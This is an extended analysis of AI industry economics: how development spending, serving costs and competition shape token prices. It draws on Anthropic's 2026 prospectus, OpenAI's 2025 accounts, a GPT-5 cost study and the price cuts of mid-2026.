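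Developers get much of their efficiency by paying for experiments, whereas the small spending model above treated efficiency as free. Part of the rise in development cost therefore comes from the same research that makes tokens cheaper. A developer that stopped paying for this research would get the savings only later, by copying others.

### Models trained with less compute

Developers don't always make the next model larger. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

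Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, then refine it in post-training, often by reinforcement learning. From late 2024, new post-training methods let OpenAI cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

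Amodei's argument implies that OpenAI should have spent the full $200 million again to get a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't do so quickly enough. Post-training a larger model would have needed more experiments and data, and Anthropic's models were already winning customers in coding. Competition pushed OpenAI towards a smaller, faster final run.

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth at the trend of fivefold a year would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. The trend follows the models with the most training compute, which weren't always the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

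Grogan takes GPT-5 as proof that frontier capability no longer requires enormous spending on pre-training. That may well be right, but OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute nearly doubled in the year it released GPT-5. The company put its savings into post-training and experiments. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that developers don't need to build a larger model each time, but not that efficiency lowers their development costs.

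Epoch AI expected the pause in scaling to be short, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival the whole training budget. It forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI seldom publishes such figures, so outsiders can't readily check the forecast. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known.

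Grogan also offers a different explanation for high spending, that some investors profit from it. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 and is also one of its main suppliers of computing. An investor that earns money when a developer rents more chips has little reason to press it to save. If this explains much of the growth in spending, it could fall suddenly when such investors change their minds, even if larger models are still worth building. Most of the 2026 surge in revenue came after Grogan wrote in March, and that revenue makes it harder to attribute the spending to investors alone.

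### What could stop the growth

Diminishing returns would most directly stop developers from putting efficiency gains into larger models. In Epoch AI's scenario for a saturated market, nearly everyone already has a good enough model for routine tasks, so a method that halves the compute needed also halves the compute used. Grogan sees early signs of diminishing returns in test scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 scored about 16 points more than GPT-3. That was a smaller gain than the previous one, and GPT-4 cost well over ten times as much to train. But scores near 100% have little room to rise, so a shrinking gain in points can hide a steady gain in ability. Models have also since learned to do long programming jobs, which no test from that period measured.

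Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

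Developers have added chips quickly, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years.

After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as total production. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so keeping up a 4-fold annual pace would require the industry to raise its capital spending about 2.7-fold every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Flat spending would still add chips each year, so models could keep improving, but development cost would stay very high under this limit.

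Developers may run short of money before they run short of chips. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By June, however, the five largest American cloud and internet companies were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*).

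Power and construction mostly affect timing. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so a developer can't respond quickly to a new opportunity. It can't easily reverse a decision either, because much of the capacity for 2028 depends on construction that starts in 2026.

Rules or agreements could cut development cost even if larger models remained profitable. In the hypothetical contest between two developers, a developer that halves its spending alone is worse off. If both halve their spending, their shares stay the same and each developer's profit rises from $25 billion to $37.5 billion. Amodei has since called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide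 their compute, which would let outsiders see whether such an agreement was working.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary mandatory pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute to serve customers. Development costs would then fall sharply, but developers would still have to pay for chips they had already contracted for. With more compute serving customers, token prices would probably fall faster than they do now.

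## What developers' accounts show

Total cost here means everything a developer spends over a period, including research, staff and marketing. If developers put their savings into larger models, cheaper tokens lower that total mainly by reducing the cost of serving customers. How much they lower it depends on serving's share of the total.

Until late 2026, outsiders had to work this out from leaks and estimates. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. Nobody has audited the 2026 figures yet.

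### Serving and development at Anthropic

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its costs were about $17 billion. Cost of revenue, mostly the computing that serves customers, was about $2.4 billion, which fits the 85% gross margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Research and development cost about $9.7 billion.

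| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | 14% |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | 57% |
| Everything else, such as sales and administration | $4.9 billion | 29% |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | 100% |

Anthropic's net loss for the half was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Lorica (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO* that most of it came from revaluing financial instruments that convert into shares, which is unrelated to the cost of AI. The table does include nearly all of the cost of chips. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital projects in those six months, because it rented its computing instead of buying it.

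The $9.7 billion for research almost certainly includes researchers' pay as well as computing. Tully puts Anthropic's computing of every kind at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. First-quarter computing cost less than that quarter's revenue of $4.7 billion, because each dollar of computing brought in more than a dollar of revenue. Computing for the half therefore cost less than $10.3 billion. Research and cost of revenue together come to $12.1 billion, which is too much to be computing alone.

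### What halving the serving cost would save

Research and development made up 80% of the $12.1 billion, and serving customers made up the rest. If better software had halved the cost per token of serving customers, and customers had used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have saved $1.2 billion, or 10% of the $12.1 billion and 7% of all its costs. If it had passed on the whole saving, its customers' bills would have fallen by about 7%.

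Serving makes up a somewhat larger share when only computing costs are counted. The first-quarter computing cost is uncertain, but if a dollar of computing brought in no more revenue in that quarter than in the second, the computing bill for the first half of the year was between $7.8 billion and $10.3 billion. Serving would be 23% to 31% of that, and halving the cost of serving would cut the computing bill by 12% to 15%.

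The cost of serving customers may also be higher than the cost of revenue. Anthropic has free users, and it sells some of its models through cloud companies that keep part of the price. A company can count these expenses as cost of revenue or as sales and marketing, and in the second case they would be part of the $4.9 billion. If all of the $4.9 billion went to serving customers, serving would come to $7.3 billion. The actual figure must be lower, because the $4.9 billion also pays for lawyers and accountants.

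| What halves in cost | Saving | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $1.2 billion | 7% |
| Cost of revenue and everything else outside research | $3.65 billion | 21% |
| All computing, including research | $3.9 billion to $5.1 billion | 23% to 30% |

Cheaper chips, shown in the last row, produce the largest saving in the table. Anthropic would get this saving only if it kept the money, and developers have so far spent the whole gain from cheaper chips on larger training runs.

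Cheaper serving alone could lower Anthropic's total costs by about a tenth, and by a fifth at most. Savings that large matter to a company with a 4% operating loss, but they are small compared with the growth in its costs, which rose by more than $4 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

### The third quarter

Anthropic's costs grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter. Most of the details are in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

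| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing, for serving and development | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Staff | $1.86 billion | $1.71 billion |
| All operating costs | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss. It bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts. It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

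Either the donation charge or the premium on short-term computing is enough to explain the loss. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the previous quarter. If short-term computing costs 13% more than the same computing under a long contract, the premium included in the $5.0 billion spent on it accounts for the whole $567 million loss.

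The short-term computing is more relevant to AI costs than the donation charge. A company that needs chips quickly can see its cost per token rise even as its engineers reduce the chip time each token needs. Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes largely to the more expensive short-term computing. Anthropic expects to replace this computing with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. Dina reports that TechCrunch also thought the dip was more likely temporary than lasting.

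It is unclear how much of the extra $4.3 billion of computing went to serving and how much to development. Staff costs fell because some employees' share options had fully vested, which ended that part of the expense.

Lower prices explain very little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Contract discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the 144% growth in the second quarter.

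### Does each model pay for itself?

One line of arithmetic sets out Altman and Amodei's claim that each model pays for itself and only its costlier successor causes the loss. Suppose a model costs D to develop in one year and earns m × D in gross profit the next, while its successor costs g × D. The company's result for that second year, leaving aside its other costs, is

m × D − g × D = (m − g) × D

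Each model earns back its cost if m is above one, but the company loses money in any year when g is larger than m. For example, if a $1 billion model earns $2 billion and its successor costs $4 billion, the company loses $2 billion that year. A year later the successor earns $8 billion, the next model costs $16 billion, and the loss is $8 billion. The losses grow even though every model earns twice what it cost, and they end once g is no larger than m.

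The arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about m. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho used published reports on OpenAI's finances to try to estimate it for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it as its flagship about four months later. Customers use several models at once, so the estimate counts OpenAI's revenue and inference across all its models over those four months. For the cost of development, it uses OpenAI's research spending in the four months before the launch, roughly the time since its previous flagship, o3.

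| GPT-5 study | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the four months after launch | about $6 billion |
| Inference in the same months | about $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion (a margin of about 30%) |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | about $5 billion |

On these figures m is 0.4, so GPT-5 earned back only two-fifths of its development cost. After paying for sales, administration and the staff who run its products, OpenAI probably lost money over the period even before counting research costs.

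All the inputs are estimates. GPT-5 would have recovered its costs if inference had cost $1 billion instead of $4 billion, but that would be an implausibly large error. It would also have done so if it had earned the same gross profit each month for ten months instead of four. The $5 billion research figure is the least reliable, because some of that research went into later models. If less than 40% of it belongs to GPT-5, the model did recover its costs. But GPT-5 also used research from before April 2025, which the study leaves out. The first error overstates GPT-5's cost and the second understates it, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is larger.

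Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. Even a model that loses money can attract customers and show investors progress, which helps the company raise money for the next model. That model may earn far more. OpenAI can also use what it learned from building GPT-5 in later models. These reasons justify a temporary loss only if a later model earns a great deal.

A similar test of Anthropic's accounts gives a better result. The test compares gross profit in one half-year with development costs in the previous half-year, which makes sense because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

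Anthropic's gross profit was about $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its development cost in the second half of 2025 has to be estimated. Lorica puts its 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, including $1.4 billion in the third quarter and $2.1 billion in the fourth. In the fourth quarter, Anthropic took in a little under 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so computing cost about $3 billion. In early 2025 it took in about 40 cents. If the ratio was no lower in the third quarter, computing cost at most $3.5 billion then. Computing for the half-year therefore cost up to about $6.5 billion, including the cost of serving customers. Staff cost $489 million in the third quarter, so pay for the half-year adds perhaps another $1 billion.

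Gross profit was therefore nearly twice the earlier half-year's spending on computing and staff, so m was probably close to 2. After subtracting the $4.9 billion of other costs in 2026, m would still be above 1. Anthropic also covered its current research out of its gross profit, since its second-quarter operating profit was what remained after the cost of training new models. Amodei's claim seems to hold for his company in 2026, although GPT-5 is good evidence against it as a general rule.

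Growth explains much of the result. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost five times that of the previous half-year, and almost any company would pass a test that compares last year's costs with five times the revenue. Growth has since slowed. A report cited by You and Bye says Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so sales seem to have risen only a little in August and September.

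A developer also may not be able to stop developing new models and collect the profits. If 80% of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, it might lose much of its business within a year of its last release. Development would then look more like a cost that recurs every few months than a single investment. The 80% figure doesn't prove this, however. Customers may move to each new model simply because it is available, and might have stayed with the old one if neither Anthropic nor its rivals had released anything better.

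### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises the accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Close to half of the $34 billion, including about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

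Halving OpenAI's cost of revenue gives a similar result to halving Anthropic's. The GPT-5 study estimated that OpenAI's gross margin was 30% in the last months of the year. If it was 30% all year, OpenAI's cost of revenue was about $9 billion. Halving that would have saved about $4.6 billion, or 13% of OpenAI's total costs, and left an operating loss of more than $16 billion.

The payments to Microsoft provide a rough check on the 30% margin. With a cost of revenue of $9 billion, about $7.4 billion of it went to Microsoft. The remaining payments to Microsoft come to roughly $9 billion, about what Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research and training compute that year. OpenAI had other suppliers too, so the match could be a coincidence, but a very different margin would be harder to reconcile with the totals.

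OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is easier to follow than its costs. It was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's spending on computing has also been growing about threefold a year. If both figures are right, a dollar of computing brings OpenAI about as much revenue as it did in 2025. At Anthropic, a dollar of computing brought in two and a half times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025.

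### Why one margin is 30% and the other 85%

Gross margin depends on which costs a company counts as cost of revenue. Suppose a developer's customers pay $100, some of it through a cloud company that keeps $20. The developer spends $15 on computing for paying customers and $20 on computing for free users. It has $45 left however it classifies these costs, but its gross margin can range from 45% to 85%.

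| How the developer does its accounts | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts free users and the cloud company's share as marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Counts only the cloud company's share as marketing | $100 | $35 | 65% |
| Counts both as cost of revenue | $100 | $55 | 45% |
| Leaves the cloud company's share out of revenue and counts free users as cost of revenue | $80 | $35 | 56% |

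Comparing two developers' gross margins can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to compare their profit or loss after all costs. Comparing the GPT-5 study's 30% with Anthropic's 85% can also mislead, because the 30% is an outside estimate that starts from a total for inference, while the 85% comes from Anthropic's own accounts.

Accounting differences can't explain the whole gap, though. If Anthropic counted all $4.9 billion of its other costs as cost of revenue, its gross margin would still be 55%, well above OpenAI's 30%.

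Much of the rest probably comes from differences in their customers. ChatGPT has a very large number of free users, whose tokens cost OpenAI money and bring in little. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought it at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 had each brought it more than $10 million. A developer that earns most of its revenue this way has less free usage for its paying customers to cover.

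The two margins also come from different times, the 30% from late 2025 and the 85% from early 2026, after Anthropic's revenue had grown almost fivefold in half a year. In 2025 the two companies' figures were much closer. OpenAI earned nearly 80 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft, and in the last quarter of that year Anthropic earned a little under 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Including OpenAI's payments to other suppliers would bring its figure even closer to Anthropic's.

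## Must prices recover the cost of development?

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 covered about 38% of its costs. According to Premise 4, such a gap can't last because developers must recover their development costs through prices. Total cost here means everything a developer spends, and the question is how much of it buyers end up paying.

The claim that prices must recover the cost of development could be a forecast that token prices will rise. It could also mean, more weakly, that some buyers have to keep paying more than it costs to serve them, even while most prices fall. If neither happens, investors bear the unrecovered cost.

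### Why past costs don't set today's price

In its second year, the hypothetical developer from the first section spent $110 million on development, sold tokens at $4 per million and paid $1.50 per million to serve them. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model at $3. If the developer stays at $4, it loses its customers and earns nothing towards the $110 million. If it matches the rival and still sells 30 trillion tokens, it earns $45 million after serving costs. It should keep matching the rival down to $1.50, however much it spent on development.

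Development cost affects the decision to build the next model. Suppose the successor would cost $150 million to develop, and the developer expects to sell 40 trillion tokens at $3 per million with a serving cost of $1 per million. It would earn $80 million before subtracting development cost, so it should not build the model. If enough developers reach the same conclusion, those that still build new models will face less competition and can charge more.

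When prices don't cover development costs, investment usually falls until prices rise, but this correction works less well for AI than for most industries. When a steel mill closes, its output leaves the market, but a trained model costs almost nothing to keep. Any company with enough chips can go on selling access to an open-weight model after its developer has gone bankrupt. A fall in investment would therefore raise prices mainly for abilities that no existing model has. The price of tokens from existing models could stay close to the cost of serving them.

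### The break-even price

The lowest price at which a model pays for itself is

break-even price = serving cost per token + development cost ÷ tokens sold

| Invented developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $60 million | $110 million |
| Tokens sold | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Development cost per million tokens | $6.00 | $3.67 |
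| Break-even price per million tokens | $12.00 | $5.17 |
| Actual price per million tokens | $10.00 | $4.00 |

Development cost rose 83%, but the break-even price fell 57%. If the developer had again sold only 10 trillion tokens in the second year, its break-even price would have risen to $12.50, even though serving had become much cheaper.

Actual volumes may well be growing fast enough to have this effect. If development cost grew 4-fold a year, like Anthropic's spending on compute, and tokens sold grew 10-fold, like Epoch AI's estimate of demand, development cost per token would fall by 60%. But much of the growth is in cached tokens, which sell for at most a tenth of the normal input price and so contribute little towards development cost.

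A seller can't simply raise its price to the break-even level, because the higher price reduces the number of tokens it sells. Suppose the invented developer loses 1.5% of its sales for each 1% rise in price. Raising the price from $4 to $5.17 would cut its sales to about 20 trillion tokens, which would increase the break-even price to $6.89.

For a seller whose elasticity ε is constant and above one, the most profitable price is

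best price = serving cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε measures how strongly one seller's sales respond to its price, including customers who leave for rivals. Development cost does not appear in the formula. If ε is 1.5, the most profitable price is three times the serving cost, or $4.50. The developer then earns about $75 million, so no price would recover the $110 million development cost.

### What lets a seller charge more than serving cost

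At an elasticity of 1.2, the most profitable price is six times the serving cost, while at 5 it is only 1.25 times. A seller's elasticity is lower when its model is clearly better, when customers find it expensive to switch, and when there are few other sellers.

A lead in capability doesn't last long. PitchBook, an investment research firm, says in *Anthropic* (2026) that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months. Recent leads have been shorter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index within days of Fable 5.1's release.

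PitchBook's analysts expect switching costs to last longer, because large customers build a supplier's model into their systems and rely on its support staff. Woolf disagrees, at least about programmers, who can try a new model on their code by changing one setting. Both may be right, since a company that pays Anthropic more than $10 million a year probably can't change suppliers as easily as a single programmer can.

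The number of rivals has grown. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that the index for AI inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The paper estimated these shares from proxies because it had no data on transaction volumes.

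In a textbook model where all sellers offer the same product and compete on quantity, the average margin equals this index divided by 10,000 and then by the price elasticity of total market demand. With an elasticity of one, the average margin would have fallen from 46% to 21%. Anthropic's 85% gross margin is far above that, so the number of sellers can't explain most of it. Customers must see its models as different from the others, unless its accounts leave out a large part of its serving costs.

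Roytburg reported in September 2026, using Ramp's data, that businesses were paying Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, and that Anthropic had charged nearly double all year. Some of this difference may be because Anthropic's models are larger and cost more to run.

### Charging different customers different amounts

A seller can also recover fixed costs by charging some customers more than others, which economists call price discrimination. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the most profitable way for a monopolist to do this. It treats training as already complete, so the cost of training does not affect the solution.

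In their model, each buyer has many tasks, and the seller doesn't know how much each task is worth to the buyer. A single number θ, between 0 and 1, sums up how much a buyer values computing across all its tasks. The best contract for each buyer combines an upfront fee with a price per token of

price per token = cost per token × θ ÷ φ(θ), where φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of buyers below θ, and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. The subtracted term reflects the risk that keen buyers will choose a plan meant for less keen ones. The seller limits this risk by charging more per token on the smaller plans.

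The next table applies the formulas to the worked example, in which each token costs 0.125 units of money to process. The seller offers nothing to buyers with θ below one-third.

| Buyer's θ | Tokens bought | Upfront fee | Price per extra token ÷ cost | Average price ÷ cost | Payment above cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
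| 1 | 47 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.71 |

The heaviest user pays barely more than cost for each token but contributes the most towards fixed costs. The paper's abstract mentions higher markups for more intensive users, but these are higher only in total payment above cost, not in price per token.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) revised the paper in March 2026 as *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*. In this version, the best contract is a committed budget, which the buyer pays for in advance and spends on tokens priced at marginal cost. The seller therefore earns its profit on the budget. Large companies' contracts with AI developers often work similarly, with a discount in return for a promise to spend a fixed amount.

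Price lists show another kind of price discrimination. OpenAI charges 100 times as much for an output token from GPT-6 Astra as for one from GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model in that generation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices within one company differ by up to 200-fold, and estimates that these differences are about ten times as large as the differences in cost. The tenfold estimate is uncertain because sellers don't publish serving costs by model.

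Subscriptions spread costs differently, by charging light and heavy users the same fee. According to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026), a $200 ChatGPT subscription could buy use worth as much as $14,000 at per-token prices. If serving took 15% of the per-token price, as it did for Anthropic, a subscriber who used that much would cost $2,100 to serve, $1,900 more than the fee. Covering that loss would take about 11 others on the same plan who each cost $20 to serve.

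Flat fees stop working when too many subscribers run agents all day. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, an agent tool made by another developer, and began billing that use by the token. This raised prices steeply for those users. Businesses can also undermine flat fees by buying the cheap plans meant for individuals. According to Ramp data cited by Axios, 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans.

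Advertising would let a developer earn money from people who pay nothing. It would help OpenAI most, because ChatGPT has many free users. Tangermann warns that advertising could drive customers away. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* says Anthropic isn't building an advertising network.

### Do models that cost more to train sell for more?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tests this on 18 models with known training costs and prices, using the equation

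log(price per token) = α + β × log(training cost) + error

The estimate of β is 0.43, so a model that cost ten times as much to train sells for about 2.7 times as much per token. The paper takes this to mean that developers pass on only part of the training cost and spread the rest over more customers.

The evidence is weak. The 95% interval for β runs from about zero to 0.86, and training cost explains only 22% of the variation in price. When the regression includes a separate constant for each company, β falls to 0.13. With only 12 models from nine companies, that version has almost no data left to estimate β.

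Even a precise estimate of β would not measure how much of the training cost buyers pay. Larger models cost more to train and usually more to serve, so their prices would be higher even if sellers ignored training cost. Buyers may also pay more for better models. A β below one also doesn't prove that developers recover only part of the cost. In the invented developer's second year, development made up 71% of the break-even price, so a 1% rise in development cost would raise that price by only 0.71% even if buyers paid the full development cost.

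### The price cuts of June to September 2026

The summer of 2026 was a better test of premise 4, because prices fell sharply while development spending was still rising. The table lists the main changes chronologically, mostly from Woolf's timeline. Prices are per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announces GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 / $30, the same price as GPT-5.5, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 / $6 |
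| 30 June | Anthropic | Releases Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 / $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5 at $5 / $25, the same price as earlier Opus models |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts Luna by 80% to $0.20 / $1.20 and the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% to $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's temporary price permanent |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 / $20 for three months |
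| 1 September | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's price of $10 / $50, with cached tokens 75% cheaper |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra at $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Both | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 at $4 / $20, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Replaces GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price, with cached tokens 50% cheaper |

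Price cuts often come months after a model's launch, but Luna's came after three weeks (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The two launches on 22 September were about an hour apart. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had matched the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI then offered Sol's successor at half that price.

Prices fell much more for the cheaper models than for the most expensive ones. Between June and the end of September, the price of output tokens fell 92% for Luna, 67% for Sol and 20% for Opus. Fable's price fell only for cached tokens. Astra, OpenAI's most expensive new model, cost twice as much per input token as Sol had in June. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by 20% only in November, with Fable 5.2.

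### Why prices fell

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs on the company's chips, which helped lower serving cost by 20%. Sol's experiments also raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If the two gains are separate, a token costs about 30% less to produce (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70).

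That falls well short of Luna's 80% price cut. If Luna's serving cost fell by only 30%, OpenAI's gross margin on Luna must have been at least 71% before the cut for the new price to cover that cost. OpenAI also says the new prices reflect years of improvements, but nearly all of those years came before June, when it set Luna's first price. The engineering gains therefore can't explain the whole cut unless Luna benefited far more from them than OpenAI's figures suggest.

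Lower costs explain more of the change at Anthropic. Woolf quotes the company saying that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". List prices for input and output fell 20%, and Franzen (2026) reported a 60% cut in the price of cached tokens in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the total saving on typical work at 40%, partly because the model uses fewer tokens. If token use stayed the same, the hypothetical agent job from the section on model costs would cost $20 on Opus 5.5, down from $37.50 on Opus 5.

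Competition from open-weight models is the most likely reason for the Luna price cut. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 / $0.28. Woolf concludes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on a chart of quality against cost per task that OpenAI published with the cut. Open-weight models compete most directly with small closed ones, which fits the pattern of the largest cuts at the bottom of the range. Better serving software seems a less likely reason because it should help larger models too, and Sol's price didn't change on the day of the Luna cut.

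There is some evidence against the idea that competition from open-weight models holds prices down. Few businesses in Ramp's data use these models, and posted prices barely moved when DeepSeek's cheap models arrived in January 2025. But a rival can hold prices down without winning many customers if sellers cut their prices to keep customers from leaving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls open reasoning models "implicit price ceilings" for this reason.

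Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic probably explains much of the rest. Woolf sees the sequence of cuts as tit-for-tat. The best evidence is that some discounts had end dates, since savings from better software do not expire. OpenAI planned to end Sol's discount in November, which would raise its input price by 25%. Google set introductory prices for its Gemini 4 Argon model that were due to rise to $4 / $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). Sellers offer such terms to win customers they hope to keep at the higher price.

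Lower serving costs and high margins gave sellers room to cut prices, and competition forced them to do so. Without knowing what each model costs to serve, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now sells GPT-6 Luna below cost.

### The forecasts that prices would rise

Early in 2026, several people expected AI prices to rise. In March, May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that developers would raise prices after going public "because they have to". The article compared AI developers to Uber and Amazon, which charged low prices until they had enough customers. It also reported that developers were getting some of their computing from their investors at below-market rates.

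According to Tangermann, Will Sommer of the research firm Gartner estimated in April that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 to pay for the data centres under construction. Gartner calculated that, with a 10% profit margin on each token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030.

So far these forecasts have been wrong about token prices. Anthropic released cheaper versions of its models twice in September, a few weeks before filing its prospectus, and again two weeks after. Habib's forecast was about the period after a listing, so it could still come true.

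Revenue is still far short of the $2 trillion in Gartner's warning. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year in August, roughly a nineteenth of that amount. But the 10% margin may overstate the required growth in tokens, because a seller with an 85% gross margin needs about an eighth as much revenue to earn the same gross profit.

### How large a price cut could Anthropic afford?

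Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, covered in the previous section, allow a rough test. Its revenue was $16.29 billion, and after $2.4 billion in serving costs it had a gross profit of about $13.9 billion. Research and development cost $9.7 billion. If customers had used the same number of tokens, the largest price cut that would still have let gross profit cover research and development is

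(13.9 − 9.7) ÷ 16.29 ≈ 26%

At that price, Anthropic would have had nothing left for its $4.9 billion of other costs. To cover those as well, it would have had to charge about 4% more than it did.

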